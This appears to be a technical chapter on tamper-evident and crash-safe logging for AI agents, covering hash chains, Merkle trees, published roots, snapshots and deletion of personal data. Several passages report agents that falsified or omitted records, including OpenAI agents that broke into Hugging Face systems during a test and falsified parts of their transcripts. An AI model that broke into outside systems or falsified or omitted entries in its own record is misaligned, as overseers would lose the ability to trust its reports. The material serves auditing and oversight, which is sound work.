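One experiment changed only the apparent source of a false statement. When researchers presented a model's own mistake as coming from a user, a tool or its memory, the model corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A log that didn't record the source of each piece of text would have omitted the cause of this difference.

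### Structured records compared with raw transcripts

A fair test of whether structured records help would give the same investigator the same failed runs both as raw text and as records with fixed fields. None of the results above come from such a test. Zhu's program analyses logs differently from its competitors, so we can't infer from its higher accuracy which kind of record is better.

TraceElephant, a 2026 benchmark, could support part of the comparison. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), it includes the information each agent had at every step, as well as what the agent wrote. That study removed the agents' inputs so that the logs would have the same form as those in Who&When, but a researcher could test a model on the outputs alone and then on the full records.

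In the financial experiments, fuller records revealed differences between runs that did not appear in shorter records. The experiments don't show that fuller records help engineers find faults sooner or repair them correctly more often. Khatchadourian leaves it to a future study to test whether they speed up debugging and improve reviewers' decisions.

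## Detecting changes to a log after it is written

In Khatchadourian's first experiments, the software replaced recorded tool outputs with empty lists, and nothing in the files showed the replacement. A hash chain can make such a change detectable. Each record carries a hash that depends on the record before it, so if one record is changed, the hash in the next record no longer matches it. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the technique, which is much older than AI agents, to Haber and Stornetta's work on proving when a document existed.

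### A chain over the robot's override log

The warehouse robot's override log has three records: the operator's stop, the reason for it, and the return to automatic control. Call them r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>. The chain starts from a fixed text, h<sub>0</sub>, and this formula gives each later hash:

h<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ C(r<sub>i</sub>))

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that turns any input into 64 hexadecimal characters. The symbol ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and C(r) is the record written in a standard form. For this log, the formula gives:

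- h<sub>1</sub> = SHA-256("GENESIS" ‖ C(r<sub>1</sub>))
- h<sub>2</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>1</sub> ‖ C(r<sub>2</sub>))
- h<sub>3</sub> = SHA-256(h<sub>2</sub> ‖ C(r<sub>3</sub>))

Each line of the log stores two extra fields, `prev_hash` and `hash`. On line 2 they hold h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub>. A short program can check the whole file:

```python
import hashlib, json

def chain_hash(previous, record):
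    body = {k: v for k, v in record.items()
            if k not in ("prev_hash", "hash")}
    text = json.dumps(body, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256((previous + text).encode()).hexdigest()

def first_break(records):
    previous = "GENESIS"
    for record in records:
        if record["prev_hash"] != previous:
            return record["seq"], "broken link"
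        if record["hash"] != chain_hash(previous, record):
            return record["seq"], "changed content"
        previous = record["hash"]
    return None
```

Suppose that a week later somebody changes the operator's reason on line 2 to "Pressed stop by mistake". Which check fails depends on what else that person changes:

| Change to the file | Does line 2's hash match its content? | Does line 3's `prev_hash` match line 2? | Does the last hash match a copy kept elsewhere? |
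|---|---|---|---|
| New reason only | No | Yes | Yes |
| New reason and a new hash for line 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| New reason and new hashes on lines 2 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Line 3 deleted, nothing else changed | Yes | There is no line 3 | No |

Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same SHA-256 hash, so the editor can't choose a wording that leaves h<sub>2</sub> unchanged. But the formula is public and needs no secret, so anyone who can edit the file can recalculate every hash from line 2 onwards in a fraction of a second, and then `first_break` detects no change.

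Existing software works similarly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps a chained JSONL log with "GENESIS" as its starting value and reports the position of the first mismatch. The authorisation system in *aiAuthZ* (2026) also includes a sequence number in each hash, and its checker distinguishes between gaps in the numbering, broken links and changed content.

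### Putting JSON into one canonical form

A hash depends on the exact characters in a record, and JSON allows many ways to write the same data. These two texts contain the same two values:

```json
{"from": "slow_down", "to": "stop"}
{"to":"stop","from":"slow_down"}
```

Their hashes are unrelated because their spacing and field order differ. If the warehouse moved its log into a database that returned fields in a different order, a checker that hashed the raw text would report tampering on every line, even though no value had changed.

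The usual solution is to convert each record to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, before hashing. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman as RFC 8785, defines such a form. This form has no spaces between elements and sorts the fields of every object, including nested ones, but leaves arrays in their original order. It also fixes how a program writes each number and special character, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Both texts above become `{"from":"slow_down","to":"stop"}`. The RFC is informational and not on the standards track.

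The program's `json.dumps` call produces the text that RFC 8785 specifies for the override log, whose only numbers are the whole numbers in `seq`. It would not do so for every perception snapshot. For example, Python would write a robot speed of 2.0 metres per second as `2.0`, but the canonical form is `2`.

Converting values can cause other problems. Some programs turn a time into a date object when they read it, then write it back in a different format. In Rundgren and colleagues' example, `07:45:10Z` comes back as `07:45:10.000Z`, which changes the hash even though the time is the same. Rounding can hide a real change. If a time is stored as a count of nanoseconds, somebody could often alter the last two digits without changing the hash. Storing the time as text and hashing it without conversion avoids both problems.

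A simpler method is to hash each line's bytes exactly as they are in the file. This works well for a JSONL log that no other program reformats, but exporting the log to a database would lose the bytes needed to check the hashes.

### Missing endings and false entries

*PerceptFence* (Negi and Beshane, 2026) describes software that filters what an AI assistant may see, remember and repeat while a user shares a screen. Its audit log keeps a chained list of decisions in memory. The checker detects edits to the remaining entries or changes in their order, but it accepts an empty list or one with its end cut off. Negi and Beshane therefore don't claim that the log is complete, that it would survive a crash, or that it protects against someone who controls the computer.

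The program above has the same weakness. If somebody deletes line 3, the program checks two valid lines and returns `None`, and a reader might conclude that the robot never went back to automatic control. *BioFirewall* (2026), which includes a chained log in software for screening genetic designs, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. To detect truncation, the checker must also know how long the log should be, so Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that replaying the hashes can confirm that nobody has truncated a log.

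A hash chain also protects records that were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to aider's log, then made aider write false records as it ran. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

Records can also have gaps when nobody means to deceive. The same study ran an unmodified version of SWE-agent, another coding agent. When a reply from the model contained several tool calls, SWE-agent rejected it and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of 28 records were missing replies that the model had sent, though each record still looked complete.

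Reading a log carefully is a much less reliable way to detect changes than comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues gave readers 115 original records and a copy of each with one alteration. One AI model identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. The researchers had made the alterations hard to spot, so cruder ones would probably be easier to find.

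The researchers then compared the agents' records with a separate ledger of what passed between the agent software and the model. In one set of runs, with the rules fixed beforehand, they detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The agent software did not control the ledger, but the researchers ran both, and a company that did the same could still alter both records.

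Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no hash or signature can reveal an omission. An agent might send two emails in March, both with a person's approval. Or it might send the same two emails and an unapproved third, which it leaves out of its log. The logs would be identical in both cases, including the hashes. Anyone who reads only the log can't tell which case occurred, so they can't know whether a person approved every email.

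A mail server outside the agent's control would have a record of the third email. In Zhao's invented case, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. An auditor can then investigate the extra email, though it doesn't prove that the agent misbehaved, because a person may have used the same account.

A 2026 investigation showed why an agent should not control its own record. In July, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but the agents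 had falsified parts of some of them. An overseer needs a record from a separate program that the agent can't change or imitate, because sealing the agent's own account would also preserve any falsehoods in it.

### Secret keys and outside copies

A secret key stops an editor from rebuilding the chain. The log in *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on agents that run in loops, uses this formula:

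h<sub>j</sub> = HMAC<sub>k</sub>(j ‖ e<sub>j</sub> ‖ h<sub>j−1</sub>)

Here e<sub>j</sub> is the entry, j is its position, and HMAC is a kind of hash that nobody can calculate without the key k. Somebody editing the robot's log without the key could not produce a valid hash for the new reason on line 2. They could still delete line 3 undetected, because the first two hashes would remain valid. To detect such deletions, the system stores the log's length at regular checkpoints, but it can't detect the loss of entries written since the last checkpoint.

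Anyone who checks an HMAC needs the key that created it, and could therefore forge an entry. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public key to check. The warehouse could give a regulator its public key without letting the regulator write records in its name. However, a signature doesn't protect the log from whoever holds the private key, and that party may have a reason to change the log in a dispute.

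An outside copy of the record count and latest hash can reveal changes made by someone who holds the signing key. Suppose the warehouse tells its insurer at 09:20 that the log has three records and that the last hash is h<sub>3</sub>. If a manager with the key later rewrites line 2 and rebuilds the chain, the third hash will no longer match the insurer's copy. If the manager deletes line 3, the count will be wrong. The insurer can still check its copy against the hash of the third record after new records are added.

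The insurer can't use its copy to detect changes made before 09:20. It also can't recover the original reason, because it has only a hash. A full copy of the log would include the reason, but it would also give the insurer any personal data in the log.

The copy has to be outside the control of the people who might change the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an operator keeps an append-only log on its own systems, an auditor still has to trust the operator. Software often leaves storing the copy elsewhere to the user. *BioFirewall* can export its latest hash but doesn't come with an outside party to receive it, and *aiAuthZ* provides the hash for operators to store elsewhere.

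A company can keep a chain and still delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* calculates its hashes from a digest of the content, not from the encrypted content. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, keeps the row and logs the erasure, so the chain still verifies. As with Sharif's hashed refund amounts, somebody may still be able to guess a short value from its digest.

### The design of Agent Flight Recorder

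*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in one system and measures what each part adds. The recorder intercepts an agent's tool calls. Each event has fields for the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what the software ran and what changed as a result. Three more fields cover the data the agent used, the versions of its code, and any other agent that delegated the work. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

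The recorder stores events in CBOR, a compact binary format with fixed rules for field order and numbers, to avoid the difficulties of canonical JSON. Each event contains the hash of the previous one. The recorder then groups events into batches, usually of 100, and summarises each batch with a Merkle tree. For four events with hashes a, b, c and d, it hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get a single value, called the root.

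The tree lets an auditor check one event without seeing the others. To confirm that the third event belongs to the batch, she needs only c, d, ab and the root. In a batch of 100 events, she would need about seven hashes besides the event's own. The recorder encrypts each event's contents separately, so the company can give her the key to one event and keep the rest private.

The roots also form a chain. If M<sub>t</sub> is the root of batch t, the recorder calculates:

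R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub> ‖ R<sub>t−1</sub>)

It publishes the 32-byte value R<sub>t</sub> on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. If a company later removes a whole batch, the next published value won't match.

### What the tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five versions of the recorder, each with one more layer than the last. The timings below come from simulated runs of 10,000 events. For the detection tests, they tried each kind of tampering at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. A fork is a second version of the history that shares its beginning with the first.

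| Version | Median time per event (microseconds) | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reordering detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Structured CBOR | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle tree | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

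No version raised a false alarm. The hash chain missed only changes to the last event, since no later event contained its hash. The Merkle tree detected those changes because it kept a hash of every event in the batch. Forks went undetected until the researchers published the roots, because each forked history was internally consistent.

The detection rates for the middle versions apply only to a careless attacker. A chain without outside copies can't expose someone who recalculates all the later hashes, so the 90% must come from changes that left those hashes alone. A Merkle tree stored on the attacker's own machine has the same weakness. Detecting an attacker who controls the computer and rebuilds everything depends mostly on the published roots.

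The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, which is about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes more than plain JSON. The paper's summary mistakenly presents the totals as the amounts added. Even the total time is trivial compared with a call to a language model. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more because the recorder prepares a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch, but a company could run that step in the background. The researchers also replayed 38 events from five real SWE-agent runs, where the full system added about 14 microseconds.

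Publishing more often costs more but leaves less time for undetected changes. The researchers measured 100 transactions on a test network and estimated the cost of publishing 100,000 events, assuming one event per second and fixed prices:

| Events per batch | Time before publication | Cost on a cheaper secondary network | Cost on Ethereum's main network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
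| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

### The recorder's assumptions

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over the agent's computer at some point. They require at least one of three conditions to hold: the published roots stay available and unchanged, the keys and any outside monitors stay secure, or a copy of the raw log exists on another machine. The first condition is enough to detect a change but not to recover the original, so if the attacker destroys the only copy of the log, the roots prove only that a log existed.

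Nobody can trust what the recorder writes after the takeover. The recorder is also not designed to guarantee a complete log. If an agent acts without going through it, the log will have no entry for that action, and the hashes will still match. A company can also delay publishing a root to give itself more time to change the batch, so someone outside the company has to notice when a root is late.

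The researchers didn't compare the blockchain with simpler outside copies. They accept that a hash chain in storage that prevents overwriting is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who already trust the same one. They consider a public blockchain justified when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to hold the evidence. The warehouse and its insurer could agree on someone in advance. Sending the insurer the record count and the latest hash every evening would cost almost nothing, but would leave up to a day in which someone could change the log undetected.

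## Choosing between a snapshot and an append-only log

JSON and JSONL determine how data looks in a file. A separate rule determines whether software may replace or delete what it wrote earlier, so a file's name doesn't show whether it is an append-only log. A hash chain protects a log of that kind.

NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Observability Format (ATOF)* describes software that writes each event in an agent's run as a line of JSONL. The software's `mode` setting can be `append`, the default, or `overwrite`. NVIDIA's sample configuration uses `overwrite` for `events.jsonl`, so a second run would replace the record of the first. But JSON files can form a permanent history. The warehouse robot writes each decision's perception snapshot to a new folder, and those files preserve the whole run if nobody changes them.

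An event log may also delete old events. ZeroClaw is a program that runs AI agents, and according to its *Logs & observability*, a new installation keeps a "rolling" log of 200 events. The software adds each event to the end of a JSONL file and trims the file once it passes the limit. ZeroClaw's *Module writer*, a page for programmers, describes this component as append-only, although it also removes old lines. If ZeroClaw had logged Nakajima's demonstration run of 671 events this way, only about the last 200 would remain. ZeroClaw's *日志与可观测性*, a Chinese edition of the documentation, lists two other settings. With `full`, the software keeps every event and the operator manages the files, and with `none`, it writes no events to disk.

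A rolling log, which discards old events as new ones arrive, works well for checking on a program that is running now. A car's event data recorder also discards old readings, but it saves the latest ones when the car crashes. Without a trigger like that, an overseer who hears about a bad refund a day later may find only 200 unrelated events in the log.

### What a crash leaves behind

A simple program saves a snapshot as a single JSON file by opening the old file, which empties it, and then writing the new version. If the robot's computer loses power before the write finishes, the old state is gone and the new one is incomplete.

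A program that logs events to a JSON array normally writes the closing bracket when the run ends. If it crashes first, an ordinary JSON reader rejects the whole file, even if it contains thousands of complete events, though somebody can usually repair it by hand. The program could instead rewrite the array after every event, but for 10,000 events of 1 KB each it would write about 50 GB to produce a 10 MB file. Long arrays are also awkward to read. *JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Text Sequences* (Williams, 2015) gives the example of a million 1 KB values, where most software of the time had to read the whole gigabyte before producing any results.

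If a crash or power failure interrupts writing, a JSONL file usually loses only its end, because each earlier line is complete without the later ones. How much it loses depends on how far the data had got on its way to the disk. A program first collects text in its own memory, then "flushes" it to the operating system. Flushed data survives if the program crashes, but not necessarily if the machine loses power. To protect against a power failure, the program must also call `fsync`, which waits until the data is on the disk.

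NVIDIA's software flushes each record but doesn't call `fsync`, so it can lose recent events in a power failure. It can also lose an event if the program stops before the event reaches the file writer. ZeroClaw forces every line to disk before the program continues, which is safer but slower. A shop might reserve this method for payments and overrides.

### Replacing a snapshot safely

A program that keeps only the latest snapshot should never write over its one good copy. It should write the new version to a temporary file, force that file to disk, and rename it over the old one. On Linux, a Python program could do it like this:

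```python
import json, os

def replace_json(path, value):
    temporary = path + ".new"
    with open(temporary, "w", encoding="utf-8") as f:
        json.dump(value, f)
        f.flush()
        os.fsync(f.fileno())
    os.replace(temporary, path)
    folder = os.open(os.path.dirname(path) or ".", os.O_RDONLY)
    os.fsync(folder)
    os.close(folder)
```

The renaming step, `os.replace`, is atomic on most file systems, meaning that a reader finds either the complete old file or the complete new one, even after a crash. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 configurations of six Linux file systems by generating disk states that a crash could leave. Renames seemed to be atomic on all the file systems with modern crash protection, although the method can't prove that no failures exist.

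Programmers easily forget the first `fsync` because the program appears to work without it. In 2022, Linux developers discussed how a power failure during a save in the text editor vim could destroy both the old and new contents of a file. Ts'o (2022), who maintains the widely used Linux file system ext4, replied in *ext4* that programs should call `fsync` before the rename. The file system has some protection for programs that omit this step, but under the settings discussed, they could still lose data for up to about five seconds. Ts'o stressed that ext4 had never guaranteed their safety.

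The last three lines of the function force the rename itself to disk. Pillai and colleagues also examined 11 applications, including well-known databases, and found that seven could lose data that users would expect to be safe, often because the software hadn't forced folder changes to disk.

### Recovering from an incomplete last line

Suppose a crash cuts off the third record in the robot's override log. If the program restarts and immediately appends record 4, the new text joins the fragment:

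```text
{"seq":2,"event":"reason","text":"Person was walking backwards"}
{"seq":3,"event":"rel{"seq":4,"event":"override","to":"stop"}
```

If a log ends with an incomplete line, the next record is appended to that same line. A reader can't parse the result, so the log loses a good record as well as the damaged one. The program should check that the file ends with a newline before it appends anything. If the last line is incomplete, the program can move the fragment to a separate file and log a recovery event with the time and the number of bytes moved. Without that entry, an investigator couldn't tell the repair from a deletion. If the last line lacks only its newline, the program can add one.

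In Williams's format, the program instead writes a special separator character before every JSON value and a newline after it. A reader that finds a damaged record skips to the next separator, so the record after it is still readable. But the result isn't JSONL, and many JSONL tools would reject it. Williams also warns that a reference to the nth record is unreliable if earlier records may be missing. A complaint about an override should therefore cite the override's `seq` number or identifier, not its line number.

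Some JSONL readers, including the one in Bernstein's *Append-only JSONL memory log* (part of the documentation for an agent tool), skip any line they can't parse so that one bad line doesn't make the file unusable. But the skipped line may record an override that an investigator needs, so the reader should report how many lines it skipped and any gap in the `seq` numbers.

### Whether appending a line is always atomic

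Bernstein's documentation also makes a common claim, that appending to a JSONL file is atomic at the level of a line. People use this claim to mean at least three things:

| Meaning | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Two programs that append to one file won't overwrite each other | Yes, on a local file system that follows the POSIX standard, if both use append mode |
| Their lines won't get mixed together | Often, but the standard doesn't guarantee it for a whole line |
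| A crash leaves either the complete line or none of it | No |

POSIX defines how programs use files on Unix-like systems. When a program opens a file in append mode, the system moves to the end of the file before each write and allows no other change to the file in between, according to The Open Group's *pwrite, write*. Some network file systems only imitate this behaviour, so two machines that append to a shared file may still overwrite each other's records.

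Lines from different programs can get mixed because a single line may take more than one write. If the disk is nearly full or a signal interrupts the program, the system may accept only part of the data. The program then has to write the rest separately, and another program's line may land between the two parts. A programming library may also split a long line, and the standard doesn't cover the library's buffering. The Open Group advises programmers to use some form of concurrency control. Data from different writers stays separate below a size limit called `PIPE_BUF`, but only in pipes, which carry data between programs. Programmers sometimes rely on this limit for ordinary files, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

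The claim fails most clearly after a crash. Pillai and colleagues found that none of the 16 configurations kept an append atomic when it covered several blocks, the fixed-size units in which a file system stores data. Most preserved an intact portion from the start of the append. Even short records can cross a block boundary, as about a quarter of 1 KB records would with 4 KB blocks.

Since 2014, some Linux file systems have gained support for atomic writes, but only with direct I/O, which bypasses the operating system's usual memory buffer (Corbet, 2026). On ext4, the storage device must support atomic writes too, according to the kernel documentation *Atomic Block Writes*. A logger that uses its programming language's normal file functions makes buffered writes, so it gets no benefit. Its designer should assume that the last line may be incomplete.

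### Several programs writing to one log

Even atomic appends wouldn't keep a shared log in order. Suppose two programs both read 3 as the last `seq` in the override log, and each appends a record numbered 4. Both lines are complete, but their numbers don't show which came first. If the log has a hash chain, both records will also link to record 3.

The programs could take turns by locking the file, or each could write its own file for somebody to merge later. Bernstein's documentation recommends SQLite, a small database, for programs that need a strict order. A company can also send every event through a single writer that assigns the numbers.

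*L3M* (2026) describes an agent system with a single writer. Other components only post messages to a queue. The writer takes the messages, appends those consistent with the log, and decides what the agent should do next. It stores that decision before starting the action. If the process stops at any point, the next pass can read the log and repair the run.

The log alone isn't enough to determine what happened outside the computer. Suppose the shop's program stops after sending a $40 refund but before logging the payment provider's reply. The log then shows a planned refund with no result, so the program should check with the provider whether the refund went through before trying again.

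### The storage needed for 10,000 steps

Suppose an agent runs for 10,000 steps, its full state takes up 200 KB, and each step produces an event of 1 KB. The totals below count a megabyte as 1,000 KB:

| Design | Snapshots | Events | Total | Events to apply to reach a chosen state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at every step | 10,000 × 200 KB | None | 2 GB | None |
| Events alone | None | 10,000 × 1 KB | 10 MB | Up to 10,000 |
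| Events plus a snapshot every 100 steps | 100 × 200 KB | 10,000 × 1 KB | 30 MB | At most 99 |

The combined design uses 1.5% of the space needed to store a snapshot at every step. To find the state after step 7,431, a program loads the snapshot from step 7,400 and applies 31 events.

This saving depends on the event describing everything that changed. A refund changes only a few fields of an agent's state, so 1 KB is enough to record it. The warehouse robot's perception also changes when people move around, whether or not its software does anything. If nearly all of its 200 KB perception changes at each step, an event that records every change would also take about 200 KB.

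A snapshot can also share unchanged data with the previous version and store only what is new, instead of copying everything. This method is called copy-on-write. *Planarian* (2026) describes software that uses it to save an agent's sandbox, the isolated environment the agent works in, after every tool call. On nine system-administration tasks, these snapshots added 1% to the running time, while full copies added 20%. The researchers replayed recorded tool calls so that variations in a live model's answers wouldn't affect the comparison. Most of the tasks changed few files, and the added time could be greater for an agent that rewrites large ones.

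### How often to take a snapshot

The interval of 100 steps was an arbitrary choice. A simple model gives the interval with the lowest total cost.

Let k be the number of steps between snapshots, S the size of the state, and c the cost of storing one unit of it. A snapshot costs cS, so snapshots cost cS/k per step. To reconstruct a randomly chosen state, a program has to apply between 0 and k − 1 events, or roughly k/2 on average. If people request q reconstructions per step and it costs t to apply one event, reconstruction costs about qtk/2 per step. The total is:

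C(k) = cS/k + qtk/2

Storage gets cheaper as k grows, while reconstruction gets more expensive. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−cS/k² + qt/2 = 0

k = √(2cS/(qt))

At this interval, the two costs are equal. Event storage doesn't affect the result because the system keeps every event whatever the interval.

Suppose storage costs $0.50 per GB for the whole retention period, so one 200 KB snapshot costs $0.0001. A program applies each event in a millisecond while an engineer waits, and her time costs $72 an hour, so t is $0.00002. If she needs one reconstruction for every 1,000 steps, q is 0.001 and the best interval is 100 steps.

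Over 10,000 steps, the snapshots would cost one cent and her waiting time would cost another. An interval of 50 or 200 steps would raise the total from 2 cents to 2.5, so the shop doesn't need to measure these quantities precisely. Only extreme choices would cost much more. Taking a snapshot at every step, or only one at the end of the run, would bring the total to about a dollar.

The model assumes that all snapshots are the same size, all events take the same amount of work to apply, and people are equally likely to ask about any step. It also leaves out any delay to the agent from writing a snapshot. Adding a penalty w for that delay changes cS to cS + w in the formula, which makes the best interval longer.

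The least realistic assumption is probably that investigators are equally interested in every step, since they mostly ask about accidents, complaints and overrides. The shop could keep taking snapshots at its regular interval and take an extra one whenever a person intervenes.

### Combining a log with snapshots

Existing agent software uses both approaches. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) compares two widely used systems. LangGraph resumes an interrupted run from its last saved checkpoint, while Temporal stores every step in an append-only history and recovers by replaying it.

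Replaying a long history takes time. *Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that keeps its records in daily JSONL files and, by default, loads only the last 30 days into memory at startup. Older records stay on disk, where an investigator can still read them.

*ChronoMem* (2026) combines a log of every change to an agent's memory with snapshots of the whole memory, so that a user can return to an earlier version without replaying the entire log. Each snapshot is associated with the number of the last event it includes, which prevents a program from applying the same event twice. Suppose the shop's state contains the day's refund total, and the latest snapshot includes a $40 refund from event 200. A program that loaded the snapshot and applied event 200 again would count the $40 twice. If the snapshot contains `"last_seq": 200`, the program can start at event 201.

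The software should write the event before any snapshot that includes it. If it crashes between the two writes, it can load an older snapshot and apply the events logged since. If it wrote the snapshot first, a crash could leave a changed state with no event recording the change.

NVIDIA's ATOF puts both kinds of record in one JSONL file. The first record of a model call in an agent's session contains the complete conversation. Later records normally contain only the system's instructions, the latest user message and everything after it. When the agent replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, the next record is complete again. This saves space, but a reader who loses the complete record can't recover the full conversation from a later one. An operator can turn on `enable_full_payloads` to record every request in full, except for anything the software has removed as sensitive.

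Storing periodic snapshots alongside the log also lets a program check its own records. It can load the snapshot from event 100, apply the next 100 events and compare the result with the snapshot from event 200. A difference could mean that an event is missing or that the code for applying events has changed.

### Changing the schema over time

A team can replace its latest snapshot with one in a new format, but an append-only log keeps records in every format the team has used. ZeroClaw handles this by giving each line a `schema_version` and converting old lines at startup. It converts any version 1 lines to version 2 in a temporary file, then renames that file over the log. If the conversion fails, ZeroClaw logs a warning and continues to add version 2 lines. The version 1 lines stay in the log, but the current reader can't load them, so a search may return only part of the history.

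Rewriting also breaks the append-only rule and invalidates any hashes computed from the old lines. A program can avoid this by leaving the log alone and converting each record when it reads it. Suppose the shop used to record refunds in dollars and now records them in cents:

```python
def read_event(line):
    event = json.loads(line)
    if event["schema_version"] == "1.0":
        event["amount_cents"] = round(event.pop("amount_usd") * 100)
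        event["schema_version"] = "2.0"
    return event
```

The shop has to keep this code for as long as it keeps the old records. Conversion can't supply information that nobody recorded, so a new required field should have an explicit value for "unknown". For example, filling in Sharif's `record_phase` field with "before" on old records would create false evidence that a check came before the action.

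If the code that applies events has changed, replaying the log may not reproduce the original state. For example, if the shop fixes an error in how that code totals refunds, rebuilding last year's state will give the correct total, not the wrong one the agent used. A snapshot from that time would preserve the wrong figure, as Allegheny County's stored scores did.

### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

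Shahid and colleagues' advice to store sensitive content separately would let a company erase personal data without editing its log. In this example, the log contains only a reference to a customer's message:

```json
{"seq":57,"event":"message","order":"1182","content_ref":"c-771"}
{"seq":912,"event":"erased","content_ref":"c-771","reason":"request"}
```

The message itself is in a separate store that allows deletion. When the customer asks the shop to erase it, the shop deletes item c-771 and adds line 912, called a tombstone, to the log. A later reader can see that a message existed and that the shop erased it, but can't read its contents. A program that reconstructs an affected state should report the content as erased, not return an empty message.

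*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, describes a test format in which a checker compares tombstones with a separate ledger of deletions and reports a specific violation if a tombstone is missing from the ledger. This helps find incomplete deletions, but a match doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

Snapshots are likely to create extra copies of personal data. If a customer's address enters the agent's state at step 50 and stays there, all 100 snapshots in the 10,000-step run will contain it. The shop could keep only a reference in the snapshots as well, or delete the affected snapshots and rebuild them. It also has to deal with copies in backups. Storing content separately doesn't remove all personal data, because the order number left in the log may still identify the customer through the shop's other records.

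A company can also collect less data. By default, ZeroClaw scans an agent's tool inputs and outputs for sensitive data and shortens long ones. An operator can list tools whose inputs and outputs ZeroClaw should never store. This leaves less to protect and erase, but an investigator can't recover the missing details.

Retention limits should use time, not the number of events. A busy agent could fill ZeroClaw's 200-event log in minutes, so that setting can't guarantee the six months of logs that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If a company starts a new log file each day, it can leave each file unaltered and delete it when its retention period ends. It needs a snapshot from the start of the oldest remaining day, or it can't rebuild later states. That snapshot may contain personal data from the older files, so the company has to check it before deleting those files.

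### Which record answers which question

The answers below assume that the log is complete and that each snapshot includes the number of its last event.

| Question | Record needed | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What had the robot detected when it chose to slow down? | Snapshot | One file contains all the detected objects |
| Who changed the refund, when and why? | Log | The latest state may show only the final $40 |
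| How often did operators override `slow_down` last month? | Log | A program can count the entries |
| What was the agent's full state after step 7,431? | Both | Load the snapshot from step 7,400 and apply 31 events |
| What score did the hotline worker see when she screened out the call? | Both | The log contains her decision and the snapshot contains the displayed score |
| Did the software fail to log a change? | Both | The rebuilt state may differ from the next snapshot |
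| Did a software update change how the system interprets old events? | Both | Rebuild an old state with the new code and compare it with the original snapshot |
| Did the shop erase a customer's message everywhere? | Both, plus backups | The log shows when the shop erased it, and a search of the snapshots can find remaining copies |
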